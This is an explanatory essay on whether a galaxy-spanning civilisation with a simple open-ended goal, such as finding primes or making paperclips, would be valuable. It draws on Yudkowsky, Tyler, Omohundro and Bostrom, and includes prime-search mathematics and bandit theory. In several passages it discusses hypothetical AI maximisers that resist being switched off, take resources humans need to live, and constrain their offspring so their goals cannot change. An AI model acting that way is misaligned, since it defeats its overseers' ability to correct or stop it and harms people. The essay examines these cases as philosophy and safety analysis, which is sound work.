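# Is complex technological activity across a galaxy valuable, and can futures be ranked by how interesting they are?

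## What is the disagreement about?

Value theory is the branch of philosophy about which things are good and why. Its usual examples are small, such as a pleasure, a friendship or a painting. Writers on the long-run future ask whether it would be good for a civilisation to fill a whole galaxy with machines, science and engineering, whatever the work was for.

Suppose the civilisation wants only to find prime numbers, the whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. Over millions of years it spreads across its galaxy, surrounds the stars with collectors and uses their energy to run computers that search for primes. It has mines, foundries, fleets and a large body of number theory. It makes no music and keeps no gardens unless they help the search. A second galaxy has the same stars and planets, but nothing ever lived there. Is the first galaxy better than the second,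 and if so, slightly or enormously?

Stories about runaway machines usually start with the death of everyone on Earth, which is bad enough to settle the reader's verdict before the machines have built anything. The prime-finder is imagined in an empty galaxy, where it displaced nobody, so that any verdict on it has to rest on what the galaxy contains.

The Milky Way has between 100 and 400 billion stars. The Sun radiates about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, but most stars are much dimmer, so the galaxy's total output is roughly 10³⁷ watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which is less by a factor of some 10²³ or 10²⁴. In 1964, the astrophysicist Nikolai Kardashev classed civilisations by the energy they command. According to Centauri Dreams' *How Far Can Civilization Go?* (2021), a Type I civilisation commands the energy available to humanity at that date, Type II the energy of a star like the Sun,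 and Type III the energy of all the stars in a galaxy like ours. The prime-finder is a Type III civilisation.

Whether anything could reach that stage is a separate question. Scientific American's *What is the Kardashev scale, and can we climb it?* treats the scale as a crude guide to the limits of growth, and points out that power gathered around a star has limited use until someone stores it or sends it elsewhere. *Eternity in six hours*, a paper on spreading between galaxies, is more optimistic. It describes the usual argument for expansion, which takes one particular design and shows that it would settle a galaxy in far less time than life or stars take to evolve.

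Kardashev's scale also shows why the question about value is hard. It ranks civilisations only by the power they use, so a system that finds prime numbers and a civilisation of poets would get the same rank if each used a galaxy's worth of power. Centauri Dreams explains that the scale uses energy because people can measure it, whereas nobody can measure or forecast how far a civilisation might go in art or government.

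### The exchange of 2009

The dispute comes from a blog. On 29 January 2009 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published an essay, *Value is Fragile*, on Overcoming Bias. Its thesis is that unless goals inherited reliably and in detail from human morals and "metamorals" shape the future, that future "will contain almost nothing of worth". (Metamorals are, roughly, the standards by which people criticise and revise their morals.)

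This sounds parochial, and Yudkowsky raises the objection himself. In his essay, an imagined critic sees no reason to interfere with a galactic civilisation of agents who are nothing like humans but find plenty of value in their own goals. Yudkowsky doesn't object to such a civilisation. If things go *right*, he expects strange beings who trade unimaginable goods and pursue incomprehensible objectives. But he claims that a break in the chain of inheritance would very probably produce something dull and pointless instead.

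Yudkowsky argues that human values have several components and that losing a single one can ruin the resulting future. For example, a mind might have nearly all human values and enjoy the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but not care whether it had actually done so. It would give itself those feelings without making discoveries or helping friends. He gives similar examples of a mind that does not dislike repetition and one that places no value on experience.

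Yudkowsky also argues that good things come about because some agent values them and acts to bring them about. His stock example of an agent that doesn't value them is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If machines like that hold all the power, no one is left to work towards anything else, and the universe ends up, in his phrase, "tiled with paperclips".

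Yudkowsky acknowledges that the essay states a conclusion more than it proves one, and says that the full defence draws on about three quarters of his earlier posts. Of the two steps, the causal one looks more open to objection, because good things sometimes arise as by-products. Natural selection valued nothing, yet it produced human beings and their morals. A reader asked beneath the essay whether the universe had then been terribly lucky. Yudkowsky replied that this "moral miracle" is not really a miracle, because people find the path that evolution took fortunate when they judge it by human values. His reply explains why the result looks lucky to humans, but it doesn't settle how often other processes that value nothing would produce something that humans would also prize.

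Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter, replied beneath the essay that it seemed "almost totally wrong". Tyler first objected that its central claim, that a future without human values would *probably* be dull, had no definite meaning. There are infinitely many possible goals, so the claim needs some account of how likely each one is. Tyler added that it would also help to say what "dull" means.

Tyler then proposed weighting the possible goals by listing them in order of description length, shortest first, and sampling from near the top. Tyler conceded that most of the resulting futures might be dull, but only because the dull goals would be ones that an agent can finish, such as counting to ten and then stopping. Tyler argued that goals that send an agent out across the galaxy "would almost inevitably lead to rich complexity", since turning a galaxy into paperclips requires mastering a good deal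 of science and engineering. Tyler also said that paperclips are no more boring than DNA sequences, and copying those is what most living things currently do.

At the end of the comment, Tyler wrote that a prime-seeking civilisation would be at a competitive disadvantage because its goals include a silly and arbitrary extra. It would be more likely to lose a war with aliens or face a mutiny. But Tyler saw little else wrong with it, and thought it would hardly lack science or technology.

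Readers of the blog had already met prime-seekers in Yudkowsky's *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps*, which a later repost dates to 10 August 2008. In this parable, a species has a passion for making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones, but cannot explain what makes a heap correct. Readers noticed that the correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles, so heaps of 8, 9 or 1957 (19 × 103) are incorrect. The parable is probably the background to Tyler's example, though Tyler's comment does not mention it.

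Tyler's complaint about probability is fair, since the essay offers no weighting, but it probably weakens Yudkowsky's argument only a little. That argument requires only that human values are a small target in a large space and that nothing is aiming at them, which holds under a wide range of weightings. Tyler's remark about short goals is odder, because it seems to concede more than necessary. "Make as many paperclips as possible" takes about as many words as "count to ten and then stop", so a shortest-first list would contain plenty of goals that no agent ever finishes. If Tyler is right that those goals lead to rich complexity, then even the shortest-first sample would not be mostly dull.

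A larger difficulty is that the two were partly arguing about different things. Yudkowsky's thesis is about worth, and he calls futures that lack it "dull", while Tyler's reply is about complexity. A galaxy could be extremely complex and worth nothing, in which case both would be right. Other readers made much the same objection to Tyler at the time, saying that such a place would have no scientists and no joy of discovery, only a process.

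The disagreement continues. In *Let's make paperclips!*, Venkat Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, takes a view close to Tyler's. Arun agrees that the machine would be a catastrophe for humanity, but suspects that a world committed to paperclips would be "surprisingly rich". Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restate the other side in *Losing the Future*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on superintelligence. They worry about a region of space ten thousand light years in radius where machinery encloses every star and harvests its energy, "and nobody and nothing is happy about this". That region would cover about a twenty-fifth of the Milky Way's disc, so the prime-finder's galaxy is the same scenario on a larger scale.

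### Values and goals

A thing has *intrinsic value* if it is good for its own sake, and *instrumental value* if it is good as a means to something else. Money, for example, has instrumental value.

People often value a thing both for itself and for its effects, which makes the two hard to tell apart. Arbital's *Complexity of value* discusses the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people seem to value for themselves. Freedom tends to make people happy, and to test whether it matters only for that reason, the article describes a powerful agent that cares about happiness and not at all about freedom. The agent's best plan is to create a large number of brains set to maximum happiness, and the plan has no place for freedom. Anyone who thinks that something is missing from this plan values freedom for more than its effects on happiness.

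The same test works on the prime-finder. It does science because science finds primes, and it would give up science if a more efficient method appeared. So science has only instrumental value *to the prime-finder*. This leaves open whether the science also has intrinsic value, just as a carving may be good in itself even if the mason made it purely for the wages. Tyler's argument, even if it is sound, shows only that the science would exist. Someone who wants to conclude that the galaxy is worthwhile needs a further premise about what is good.

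Goals also differ in how simple they are and whether they can be completed. A *simple goal* is one that a person can state in a few words and that refers to one kind of result, such as more paperclips or more primes. A *closed goal* is one that the agent can fully reach. With an *open-ended goal*, the agent can always achieve more, so it always has a use for further resources. Simplicity and open-endedness are independent. Counting to ten is simple and closed, while finding primes is simple and open-ended because there are infinitely many of them. Reshelving every book in a particular library is closed but not simple, since it takes a long catalogue to specify. Human values, taken together, look both complicated and open-ended.

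The question about galaxies arises only for agents with open-ended goals, which have a standing reason to expand, unlike an agent that stops after making ten paperclips. *Paperclips can't fight back* describes the general principle, which writers on AI call instrumental convergence. More resources make many different final goals easier to achieve, so agents that want quite different things may all try to acquire them. This is why, as Arun notes, the paperclip maximiser need not hate anybody. It might still resist being switched off, and might take the resources that humans need to live.

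Paperclips and primes differ in one respect that matters here. A paperclip is made of matter, and a perfect paperclip maximiser would presumably melt down its own mines and ships at the end to make the last few. A prime is a piece of information, and the search can go on for as long as there is energy to run it. So the paperclip galaxy may finish as a heap of products, while the prime-finder's galaxy remains a place where something is going on. For anyone who wants to know whether activity has value, the primes are the cleaner case. (The goal does need sharpening. A civilisation that wants the longest possible list of primes mostly needs storage, whereas one that wants the largest single prime needs ingenious tests for gigantic numbers.)

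### What would the value attach to?

People might agree that the prime-finder's galaxy is better than an empty one, but for different reasons. One might admire the *activity*, meaning the engineering, the proofs, and the coordination of fleets across thousands of light years. Another might care about the *products*, which in this case are a very long list of numbers. A third might care about the *minds* doing the work, if there are any, and how their lives go.

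Small changes to the case can separate the activity, its product and the workers' experience. If the machinery stays the same but an error at the last stage replaces every prime with a random number, the product is worthless but the activity is almost unchanged. If the correct list appears by chance on the surface of a dead planet, the product exists without any activity to produce it. The activity and the list could also both stay the same while the workers either enjoy their mathematics or are in constant pain. If they are in constant pain, then even if their number theory were excellent, many people would rank the galaxy below the empty one.

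The early discussion often failed to distinguish between activity, products and minds. A commenter on a later repost of *Value is Fragile* pointed out that a paperclip maximiser tiles the universe with paperclips, not with paperclip maximisers. Someone might find the maximiser a fascinating mind, but releasing it would still produce a universe of paperclips. Tyler's defence is mostly about activity, while Yudkowsky's image of tiling is about products. Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with minds, but they want more than happy ones, since they would also count it a tragedy if the galaxies filled up with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure.

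### Where the two sides part

The original quarrel contains at least four questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

One disagreement is about whether a simple goal requires rich activity. This question concerns engineering and how intelligent agents pursue their goals, and has little to do with values. Tyler thought the answer too obvious to discuss. Yudkowsky could accept that a simple goal requires rich activity and still hold his thesis.

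A related question is whether the richness would last. A civilisation may need a burst of invention to learn how to fill a galaxy, but very little afterwards. Since a galaxy can support activity for billions of years, an inventive first million years would be a small part of the total.

People also disagree about whether complex technological activity matters if no one experiences it. This disagreement is about value, though it also involves the factual question of whether machines that do science at this level would be conscious.

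Finally, Tyler's talk of "interesting stuff" assumes that some futures are more interesting than others and that this is a reason to prefer them. One question is whether anyone can measure how interesting a future is and rank futures by the result. The word is also ambiguous. In *Why No Interesting Unaligned Singularity?*, a forum post that reopened the argument, the poster asks why Yudkowsky is so sure that AI with non-human goals would not produce at least something amusing or cool. A commenter asks why anyone should care whether interesting things happen when no human is left to be interested. The poster replies that "interesting" just meant at least slightly valuable by human standards. The commenter had taken the word literally because they had met people who think it is better for interesting things to exist even if no sentient being is interested in them.

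A ranking would also have to include how far apart futures are in value, as well as their order. Yudkowsky wrote "almost nothing", which allows for a little value. Someone could agree with Tyler about every piece of technology in the prime-finder's galaxy and rank it above the empty one, yet still think both are so much less valuable than a flourishing civilisation that the difference between them hardly matters. Tyler's argument requires that difference to be large, and it starts from the claim that using a galaxy for anything, even finding primes, takes a great deal of science.

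## Would a civilisation that wants only primes need rich science and technology?

The argument behind Tyler's claim has five steps.

1. Finding primes is an open-ended goal, so an agent with more resources can always find more of them.
2. An agent that can plan will therefore try to get more energy, matter and computing power, and will try to keep what it has.
3. Nearly all the energy and matter in a galaxy is in or around distant stars. To use it, the agent has to travel, collect power, build computers, and protect them from accidents and rivals.
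4. Nobody can do these things without a good deal of physics, engineering and mathematics.
5. So the prime-finder will have a good deal of physics, engineering and mathematics, although it wants only primes.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro worked out most of the first three steps in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He was worried about safety, and argued that an AI system with a harmless goal might still do harm, because it would develop certain "drives" whatever its goal was. By "drive" he meant a tendency that the system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts it.

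Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) uses the stock example of a robot that wants only to win chess games. The robot cannot win if someone unplugs it, so it will protect itself and keep copies of its data in several places. It will also look for more computing power, which would make it a better player. Most resources are in space, so it has reason to explore and to reach each region before anyone else does. It has reason, too, to invent better ways of using what it has, such as solar or fusion energy.

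Omohundro's remarks on efficiency support step 4. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a conference talk transcript, Omohundro points out that a system that improves its algorithms will perform better from then on. It only has to make each discovery once, so it should make such discoveries early. The 2013 essay adds that an agent should divide its resources so that a small extra amount would bring the same benefit in any use. Omohundro applies this rule to theorems as well as to hardware. The prime-finder should therefore put more resources into number theory as long as they would yield more primes there than in machinery. That could mean a lot of theory or a little, depending on how much there is to gain.

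Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the general principle instrumental convergence. He also holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, and mentions a machine, similar to the prime-finder, that calculates decimal places of pi indefinitely. He is wary of the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so. The prime-finder would likewise do only as much science as it needed to.

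Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into mathematics. Their model divides the universe into squares. At each step the agent commits some of its resources to each square, and the amount it commits affects what it can do there. If R(t) is the agent's stock at time t, rᵢ is the amount it commits to square i, and fᵢ is the amount that comes back from that square, then

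R(t+1) = R(t) − Σ rᵢ + Σ fᵢ

where fᵢ depends on the resources, the agent's action and the state of the square. As the forum post *I was surprised that the instrumental convergence hypothesis had been proven* explains, the resources can include machines and technologies. The model can also represent space travel, by making the agent pay before it can affect a distant region. An agent in the model can therefore have a reason to acquire technology whatever it wants. But the technologies are on the menu from the start. The model explains why an agent would want them, and leaves open how much inquiry it would take to invent them, which is what step 4 is about.

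Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) challenges even the early steps, objecting that a program's goal has meaning only inside the space that the program searches. A chess program searches board positions, which don't include power stations. A short program that tests 2, 3, 4 and so on will run until someone switches it off, without ever trying to use the stars. The objection is right about such programs, so an open-ended goal is not enough by itself. The agent also needs a model of the physical world that shows how events there affect its search, and the prime-finder has one by stipulation.

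### The pebble collector and the biosphere

Steps 4 and 5 would be more convincing if simple goals had led to rich behaviour before. Silver, Singh and two colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, think this has happened. In *Reward is enough* (2021), they consider agents that receive a numerical reward at every step and try to maximise the total. They propose that this is enough to produce perception, language, social intelligence and most other abilities, as long as the environment is rich enough to require them.

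Silver and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that gets +1 whenever it collects a round pebble. To collect as many as possible, it may need to tell pebbles apart, find beaches, understand how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, invent technology, or set up a pebble-collecting corporation. Tyler had said much the same about paperclips twelve years earlier. Silver and colleagues also give a real example, the game-playing program AlphaZero. Its reward in Go was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with nothing until the end of the game, and it discovered new openings and surprising shapes. With the same method it learned quite different skills in chess. This example favours the theory a little more than primes would, because AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did.

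Critics replied within about a year. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, denies that maximising reward explains knowledge, language or evolution, and traces the idea to behaviourism and to economists' picture of people as pure maximisers. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat accuses the DeepMind researchers of confirmation bias. He says they report cases that fit their hypothesis without considering other explanations, and overlook the assumptions that designers build into such systems. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) compares the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser. It accepts that maximising a single reward may produce complex, intelligent behaviour, but calls this inherently dangerous.

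Most of this criticism doesn't apply to the prime-finder. Glukhov doubts that reward can explain where intelligence comes from, but the prime-finder is intelligent from the start. There is also nobody in its galaxy for it to endanger. Roitblat's complaint does apply. The pebble passage lists things that the agent *may* need to do, and it is easy to imagine duller substitutes for most of them. An agent with a quarry and a tumbling machine could make billions of round pebbles without understanding tides or persuading anybody.

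Tyler met a similar objection in a later discussion, after arguing that a paperclip maximiser would keep something like museums because understanding its own evolution would help it guess what aliens might be like. Others replied that Tyler was looking for reasons for the machine to preserve things humans care about, instead of asking what would produce the most paperclips. That seems a fair test. By that test, the maximiser would probably keep some records, since lost information is hard to recover, but it probably wouldn't keep a hall of dinosaur skeletons.

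Natural selection is a better example than the pebbles because it actually happened. Silver and colleagues treat reproductive success as one possible reward signal, and Arun describes evolution as, in effect, an instruction to go forth and multiply. Selection for reproductive success produced orchids, whales and humans who do mathematics.

The comparison has weaknesses, though. Nearly all life on Earth was microscopic for about three billion years, so a simple target does not produce visible richness quickly or everywhere. Organisms also don't aim at reproduction. As *Scalar reward is not enough* points out, an animal has separate systems for hunger, thirst, pain and company, which evolution tuned because they tended to lead to offspring. Much of what people admire in the biosphere comes from creatures trying to meet these needs. The prime-finder, by contrast, aims at primes directly and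 can drop whatever doesn't help.

Selection also requires copies that differ and compete. Arun thinks that the future of a paperclip world depends on whether a central authority enforces the goal. Without one, machines that put slightly less effort into making paperclips and slightly more into copying themselves would take over, and paperclip-making might survive only as a vestige. A civilisation with such an authority would be more like a single organism, destroying most of its rogue parts as a body destroys cancerous cells and tolerating a few that would take too many resources to remove.

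So the comparison with evolution works best for a civilisation that is losing its goal. To keep looking for primes, a civilisation has to suppress much of the variation that made the biosphere rich, and it may be able to do so. Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies* lists self-replicating probes among the means that would serve many goals, and adds error-correcting codes to prevent copying mistakes from changing a probe's goals.

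### Unknown threats and the speed of light

*Paperclips can't fight back*, the 2026 essay on instrumental convergence, gives a reason to expect variety even if the goal never decays. An agent that sets out to fill the universe with paperclips knows little about what it will meet. Over thousands of years, surprises as large as a new kind of ice age keep occurring. Instinct doesn't prepare an animal for them, which is arguably why higher intelligence evolved. Paperclips are no use in an emergency, so a competent paperclip maximiser will put a significant share of its resources into flexible intelligence, which would probably have to understand more than paperclips.

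This much is compatible with one enormous brain in the middle of a mass of paperclips, but the essayist argues that distance requires capable intelligence to be spread throughout the territory. When communication is slow or resource-intensive, designers of computer systems move the computing close to the information it needs, and high-frequency traders pay to keep their machines near the exchange. In a settled galaxy, a threat could appear almost anywhere and might need a response long before the centre could learn of it and send instructions. A radio message takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way's disc, and the essayist doubts that any discovery will get round the speed of light.

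The essayist argues that these local intelligences would be separate individuals that differ from one another. Minds that are light years apart learn of events at different times, and a small difference in information can call for a very different plan. They also live in different surroundings with different dangers. Each could carry every skill the civilisation has ever learned, but a mind that specialises in local conditions can make routine decisions with fewer resources, and in a contest between two factions the specialists should tend to win. The essayist therefore expects more individuals where threats must be answered faster, and more varied ones where surroundings differ more. They would all share a final goal, but the essayist doesn't think this makes them one mind, since almost any two humans share over 99.5% of their DNA, and identical twins are still two people.

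The commenters mostly questioned whether such a civilisation would be valuable, even with rich science and technology. One was not reassured by the prospect of minds that could think their own thoughts only in the service of paperclips, and that might have nothing like fun. The essayist replied that evolution also optimised for something most people don't share as a goal, yet people matter. The essayist expected designed minds to have the main features of human experience, because those features are useful. The commenter partly agreed, and thought there was a good chance that the minds would enjoy planning the defence of their paperclips. But the commenter said they might also live in constant worry, and would prefer an empty universe to that.

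Another commenter said that a council of diverse intelligences on every planet could still have no value, because its members might be in torment if torment produced more paperclips, or might not matter morally. The essayist asked how to define torment for minds unlike human brains, and whether every negative reward would count.

The same commenter objected to the mechanism itself, because a machine that wants paperclips has to make sure that its distant offspring keep wanting them, no matter what happens. The essayist replied that people need to worry less about specifying goals exactly if many different starting points lead to a universe of diverse individuals. This answers the fear of a barren outcome, but it doesn't change the machine's incentives. A machine that saw that its offspring might stop wanting paperclips would have a reason to keep its outposts alike and to limit how freely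 they think.

The inference from distance to local intelligence looks sound, but the further inference to diversity is weaker. Outposts with one shared design could hold different data, just as identical thermostats can keep different rooms at different temperatures. The amount of intelligence needed also depends on the amount of danger, as the essayist acknowledges. In an empty galaxy, the prime-finder has no known rivals, so the only dangers are natural hazards and possible visitors.

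The essay does not consider another difference between the prime-finder and the paperclip maximiser. The prime-finder fills its galaxy with computers, which, unlike paperclips, can run a defence program when necessary. It might therefore keep most of them doing the same arithmetic until an emergency, and not need a separate population of thinkers.

### Which primes does it want?

How much science the prime-finder needs also depends on its exact goal. Suppose it wants the longest possible list of primes. It can use an ancient method, the sieve of Eratosthenes. It lists the whole numbers from 2 upwards and crosses out every multiple of 2 except 2 itself, then does the same for 3, 5 and each later number that hasn't been crossed out. The numbers left are the primes. According to PrimePages' *The Largest Known Primes* (1994), this is the most efficient way to find all the primes below about a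 million. To go further, the civilisation can cut the number line into blocks and run much the same routine on each. It can also predict roughly how many primes it will find, because the number of primes up to n is close to n/ln n. Once it has a good sieve and good memory, it has little left to invent.

A civilisation that wants ever larger primes has a harder problem. The largest known prime in July 2026 was 2¹³⁶²⁷⁹⁸⁴¹ − 1, which has 41,024,320 digits. It is a Mersenne prime, meaning a prime of the form 2ᵖ − 1. Nearly all record primes have this form because, according to PrimePages, mathematicians prove that a very large number N is prime by using the factors of N + 1 or N − 1, and for a Mersenne number N + 1 is simply a power of two.

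The standard way to prove that 2ᵖ − 1 is prime is the Lucas–Lehmer test. For an odd prime p, the test starts with 4. Each round squares the current number, subtracts 2, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 2ᵖ − 1. After p − 2 rounds, the remainder is 0 exactly when 2ᵖ − 1 is prime. For p = 5 the divisor is 31, and the sequence runs 4, 14, 8, 0, so 31 is prime. Nobody would discover this test by sieving. Developing it took a good deal of number theory, and it makes finding record primes possible.

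Finding the largest known prime also took considerable engineering. Luke Durant, an amateur who used to work for the chipmaker Nvidia, found it in October 2024 through a volunteer project. The search used a network of thousands of graphics processors in 24 data-centre regions across 17 countries, according to New Atlas' *World's largest known prime number discovered*. Durant spent about $2 million, according to Popular Science's *Man spent $2 million to find new largest prime number*, and the previous record had stood for nearly six years. IFLScience's *Record for largest known prime number broken by amateur mathematician* explains that the project first ran a Fermat test, which a few non-primes also pass, and then the conclusive Lucas–Lehmer test.

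Engineers developed graphics processors to draw pictures, and people later found that they were good at other kinds of arithmetic. The record therefore depended partly on a civilisation that wanted many things besides primes. A civilisation that wanted only primes would have to invent such chips on purpose. It probably could, but it may miss some discoveries that a more varied civilisation makes by accident.

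Primes also differ from paperclips in that duplicates don't add to the total. If two machines in distant parts of the universe both discover the number 101, they have found only one prime. Arbital distinguishes goals that an agent can serve anywhere from goals that it can serve only in one place, which require it to bring matter and energy home. Finding primes falls between the two. The agent can work all over the galaxy, but it has to divide up the numbers and collect the results, which requires more coordination than making paperclips.

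A third goal, solving the Riemann hypothesis, sounds similar but is quite different. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, suggested that a machine given this task might take over all of Earth's resources to build supercomputers. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, concerns the distribution of the primes. Proving it is a closed goal, and on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had produced with the company's AI model Claude.

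*Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that the proof covers a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis and runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check. One team cut it to about 76,000 lines. *Történelmi pillanat* (Portfolio, 2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked the proof on his own machine and had seen confirmations from at least three other mathematicians. Minsky's machine could have stopped once it had this proof, leaving most of the planet untouched, unless it kept checking the result.

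For a prime-finder, the same theorem is only a tool. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller described a fast test that correctly distinguishes primes from non-primes if the generalised hypothesis is true, and the proof shows that this condition holds. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* notes that many other results also depended on the hypothesis.

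But using a theorem doesn't require anyone to understand its proof. In Kahawatungu's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, which carries an Associated Press report, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich accepts that the computer has verified the proof but says he does not understand it yet. Human mathematicians will spend years trying to understand it. A prime-finder would do so only if that helped it find the next useful theorem, which it often might but isn't guaranteed to.

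### How far could a galaxy get?

A rough estimate, original to this report, shows how valuable mathematics could be to the prime-finder. Assume 10¹¹ stars, each as bright as the Sun, that shine for ten billion years. This is somewhat generous, since most stars are dimmer. The stars would emit about 1.2 × 10⁵⁵ joules in total.

Physics sets a minimum price for ordinary computing. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 3 K, roughly the temperature of empty space, that is 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules. The galaxy can therefore pay for about 4 × 10⁷⁷ erasures. (Computers that avoid erasing bits could do better, and real ones do far worse.)

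The list-maker would run out of storage before it ran out of energy. The 10¹¹ suns contain about 10⁶⁸ atoms. If every atom stored one bit, and each prime took about nine bits to record as the gap from the previous prime, the list could hold about 10⁶⁷ primes. The sieve would use only about a millionth of the energy, even at a few hundred erasures for each whole number.

Computing power limits how large a prime a civilisation can find. A Lucas–Lehmer test takes about p squarings of a number with p binary digits, and each squaring takes about p log p steps with the best known methods. Mathematicians expect that, near p, roughly one in every p/log p prime exponents gives a Mersenne prime. The logarithms cancel when these figures are multiplied, so finding a Mersenne prime takes about p³ steps. For the current record, that is 2.5 × 10²⁴ steps. A few thousand processors, each doing 10¹³ operations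 a second, would do about 10²⁴ operations in a year, so the estimate is about the right size.

Suppose better mathematics reduced the number of steps to p². A theorem that predicted which exponents give primes would achieve this, up to a logarithmic factor, as would a test that took no more steps than a single multiplication. Nobody knows whether either exists. If each step requires one erasure, the largest exponents within reach are as follows.

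| Energy supply | Bit erasures | Exponent if the cost is p³ | Exponent if the cost is p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's present power use for one year | 2 × 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10²¹ |
| One Sun for ten billion years | 4 × 10⁶⁶ | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10³³ |
| 10¹¹ Suns for ten billion years | 4 × 10⁷⁷ | 7 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10³⁸ |

With the present method, expanding from one star to a whole galaxy makes the exponent about 4,600 times larger. The better method makes it about 10¹¹ times larger with only one star. A civilisation that stayed at home and found the better method would therefore reach an exponent more than ten million times larger than a galactic civilisation that still used the present one.

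The exponents are upper limits, because the estimate counts energy but ignores time. Each squaring in the Lucas–Lehmer test needs the result of the one before. To complete 7 × 10²⁵ squarings in ten billion years, a machine would have about four nanoseconds for each. Light travels 1.3 metres in that time, so the machine would have to be about that size. It would also have to give off roughly twice as much power as humanity now uses while staying at 3 K, which is impossible at that size. More stars would let the civilisation run more tests at once, but speeding up a single test would require a method without the long chain of steps. The p² method would also have to avoid that chain.

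Omohundro's balancing rule implies that a civilisation that wants ever larger primes should put substantial resources into number theory, perhaps before it sends a ship to a second star. This supports Tyler's view that a silly goal can require serious science, although the science might be mostly mathematics and the list-maker would need much less of it. The argument also assumes that there are better methods left to find, since a civilisation that already had the best possible primality test would gain nothing from more theory.

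## Would the activity stay varied, or settle into repetition?

A civilisation that wants to find ever larger primes may need serious number theory, but it might develop most of that theory in its first few thousand years, while its stars will shine for billions. Its behaviour after it has a good method would then determine what the galaxy is like for nearly all of its history.

Yudkowsky's essay *In Praise of Boredom* argues that a paperclip maximiser would keep using the best method it had found. Any agent that learns has to divide its effort between *exploration*, searching for better methods, and *exploitation*, using the best one it already has. A paperclip maximiser would explore a great deal at first, since an early improvement helps for the rest of time. As research brought smaller improvements, it would move resources into collecting matter and making paperclips. At every stage it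 would repeat its most efficient method, and nothing in its goal would make it mind the repetition.

People do mind repetition. Yudkowsky thinks that humans evolved boredom because it made them explore, but that they now want novelty for its own sake, much as they enjoy sex while using contraception. They want a steady supply of novelty at a middle level of generality. They don't tire of breathing, which leaves little room for variation, or of thinking, which covers endless different cases, but they do tire of replaying one level of a video game, even if the colours change slightly each time. He imagines aliens without this preference who all forever play the most exciting level of the most exciting game ever made, while machines without feelings look for a better one.

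Tyler replied beneath the essay that boredom is "a universal instrumental value". An agent in a mostly unexplored space does badly if it keeps sampling the same region, so it needs some tendency to move on. In Tyler's view, Yudkowsky's machine avoids boredom only because it has exhausted its search space, which is not true of efficient agents in general.

Both sides expect the agent to explore while there is something worth finding, but they differ over how soon that runs out. Tyler's reply gives no reason to think that the useful amount of exploring is close to the amount humans would enjoy. Boredom might be useful to a prime-finder for only the first million years, after which it would stop exploring for good.

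Even a long period of research might not involve many researchers. A commenter on *Value is Fragile* pointed out that the machine could delete its scientists once they had learned everything necessary, and that they might only ever be minor subroutines. Distance would give the machine a reason to keep some intelligence everywhere, but mostly to deal with local trouble.

Whether the prime-finder repeats itself also depends on how closely one looks. It could test a new number every time, but it would run the same test on each. Any claim about variety therefore needs a *sameness rule* for deciding when two things count as the same kind. The economist Robin Hanson objected to Yudkowsky that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way for years. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was describing their lives too broadly, and asked whether those people watch the same film every time they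 go to the cinema.

### How much exploring is worthwhile?

Mathematicians study this trade-off with the *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after an old slang term for a slot machine. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes the basic version, in which a player chooses one of several machines at each step. Each machine pays out at random, with fixed odds that the player doesn't know. The player's *regret* is the expected shortfall compared with playing the best machine every time.

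Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins found a lower limit on how often the player has to choose an inferior machine. As *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) states it, if N is the number of times the player chooses a particular inferior machine in T trials, then

E[N] ≥ (1/D + o(1)) ln T

where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as T grows. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly the results would reveal that a machine is not as good as the best one. If the inferior machine pays with probability p and the best with probability q, and every prize is the same size, then

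D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose one method of finding primes succeeds 50% of the time and another 60%. Then D is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.0204, and 1/D is about 49. These figures leave out the shrinking term.

| Total trials | Trials of the worse method | Share of all trials |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | about 680 | 0.07% |
| 10¹² | about 1,350 | 0.00000014% |
| 4 × 10⁷⁷ | about 8,750 | 2 × 10⁻⁷² % |

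The last row allows one trial for every bit that could be erased using the energy of the galaxy's starlight. In a million trials, the 680 poor choices reduce the expected number of successes by about 68, out of 600,000.

A lower limit doesn't prove Yudkowsky's point, because the agent might have to explore far more than the minimum. But *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* also reports that researchers have found algorithms whose regret grows only logarithmically, sometimes with the same constant. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi analyse a simple one. At step t, the player works out a score for each machine,

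average payout so far + √(α ln t / 2n)

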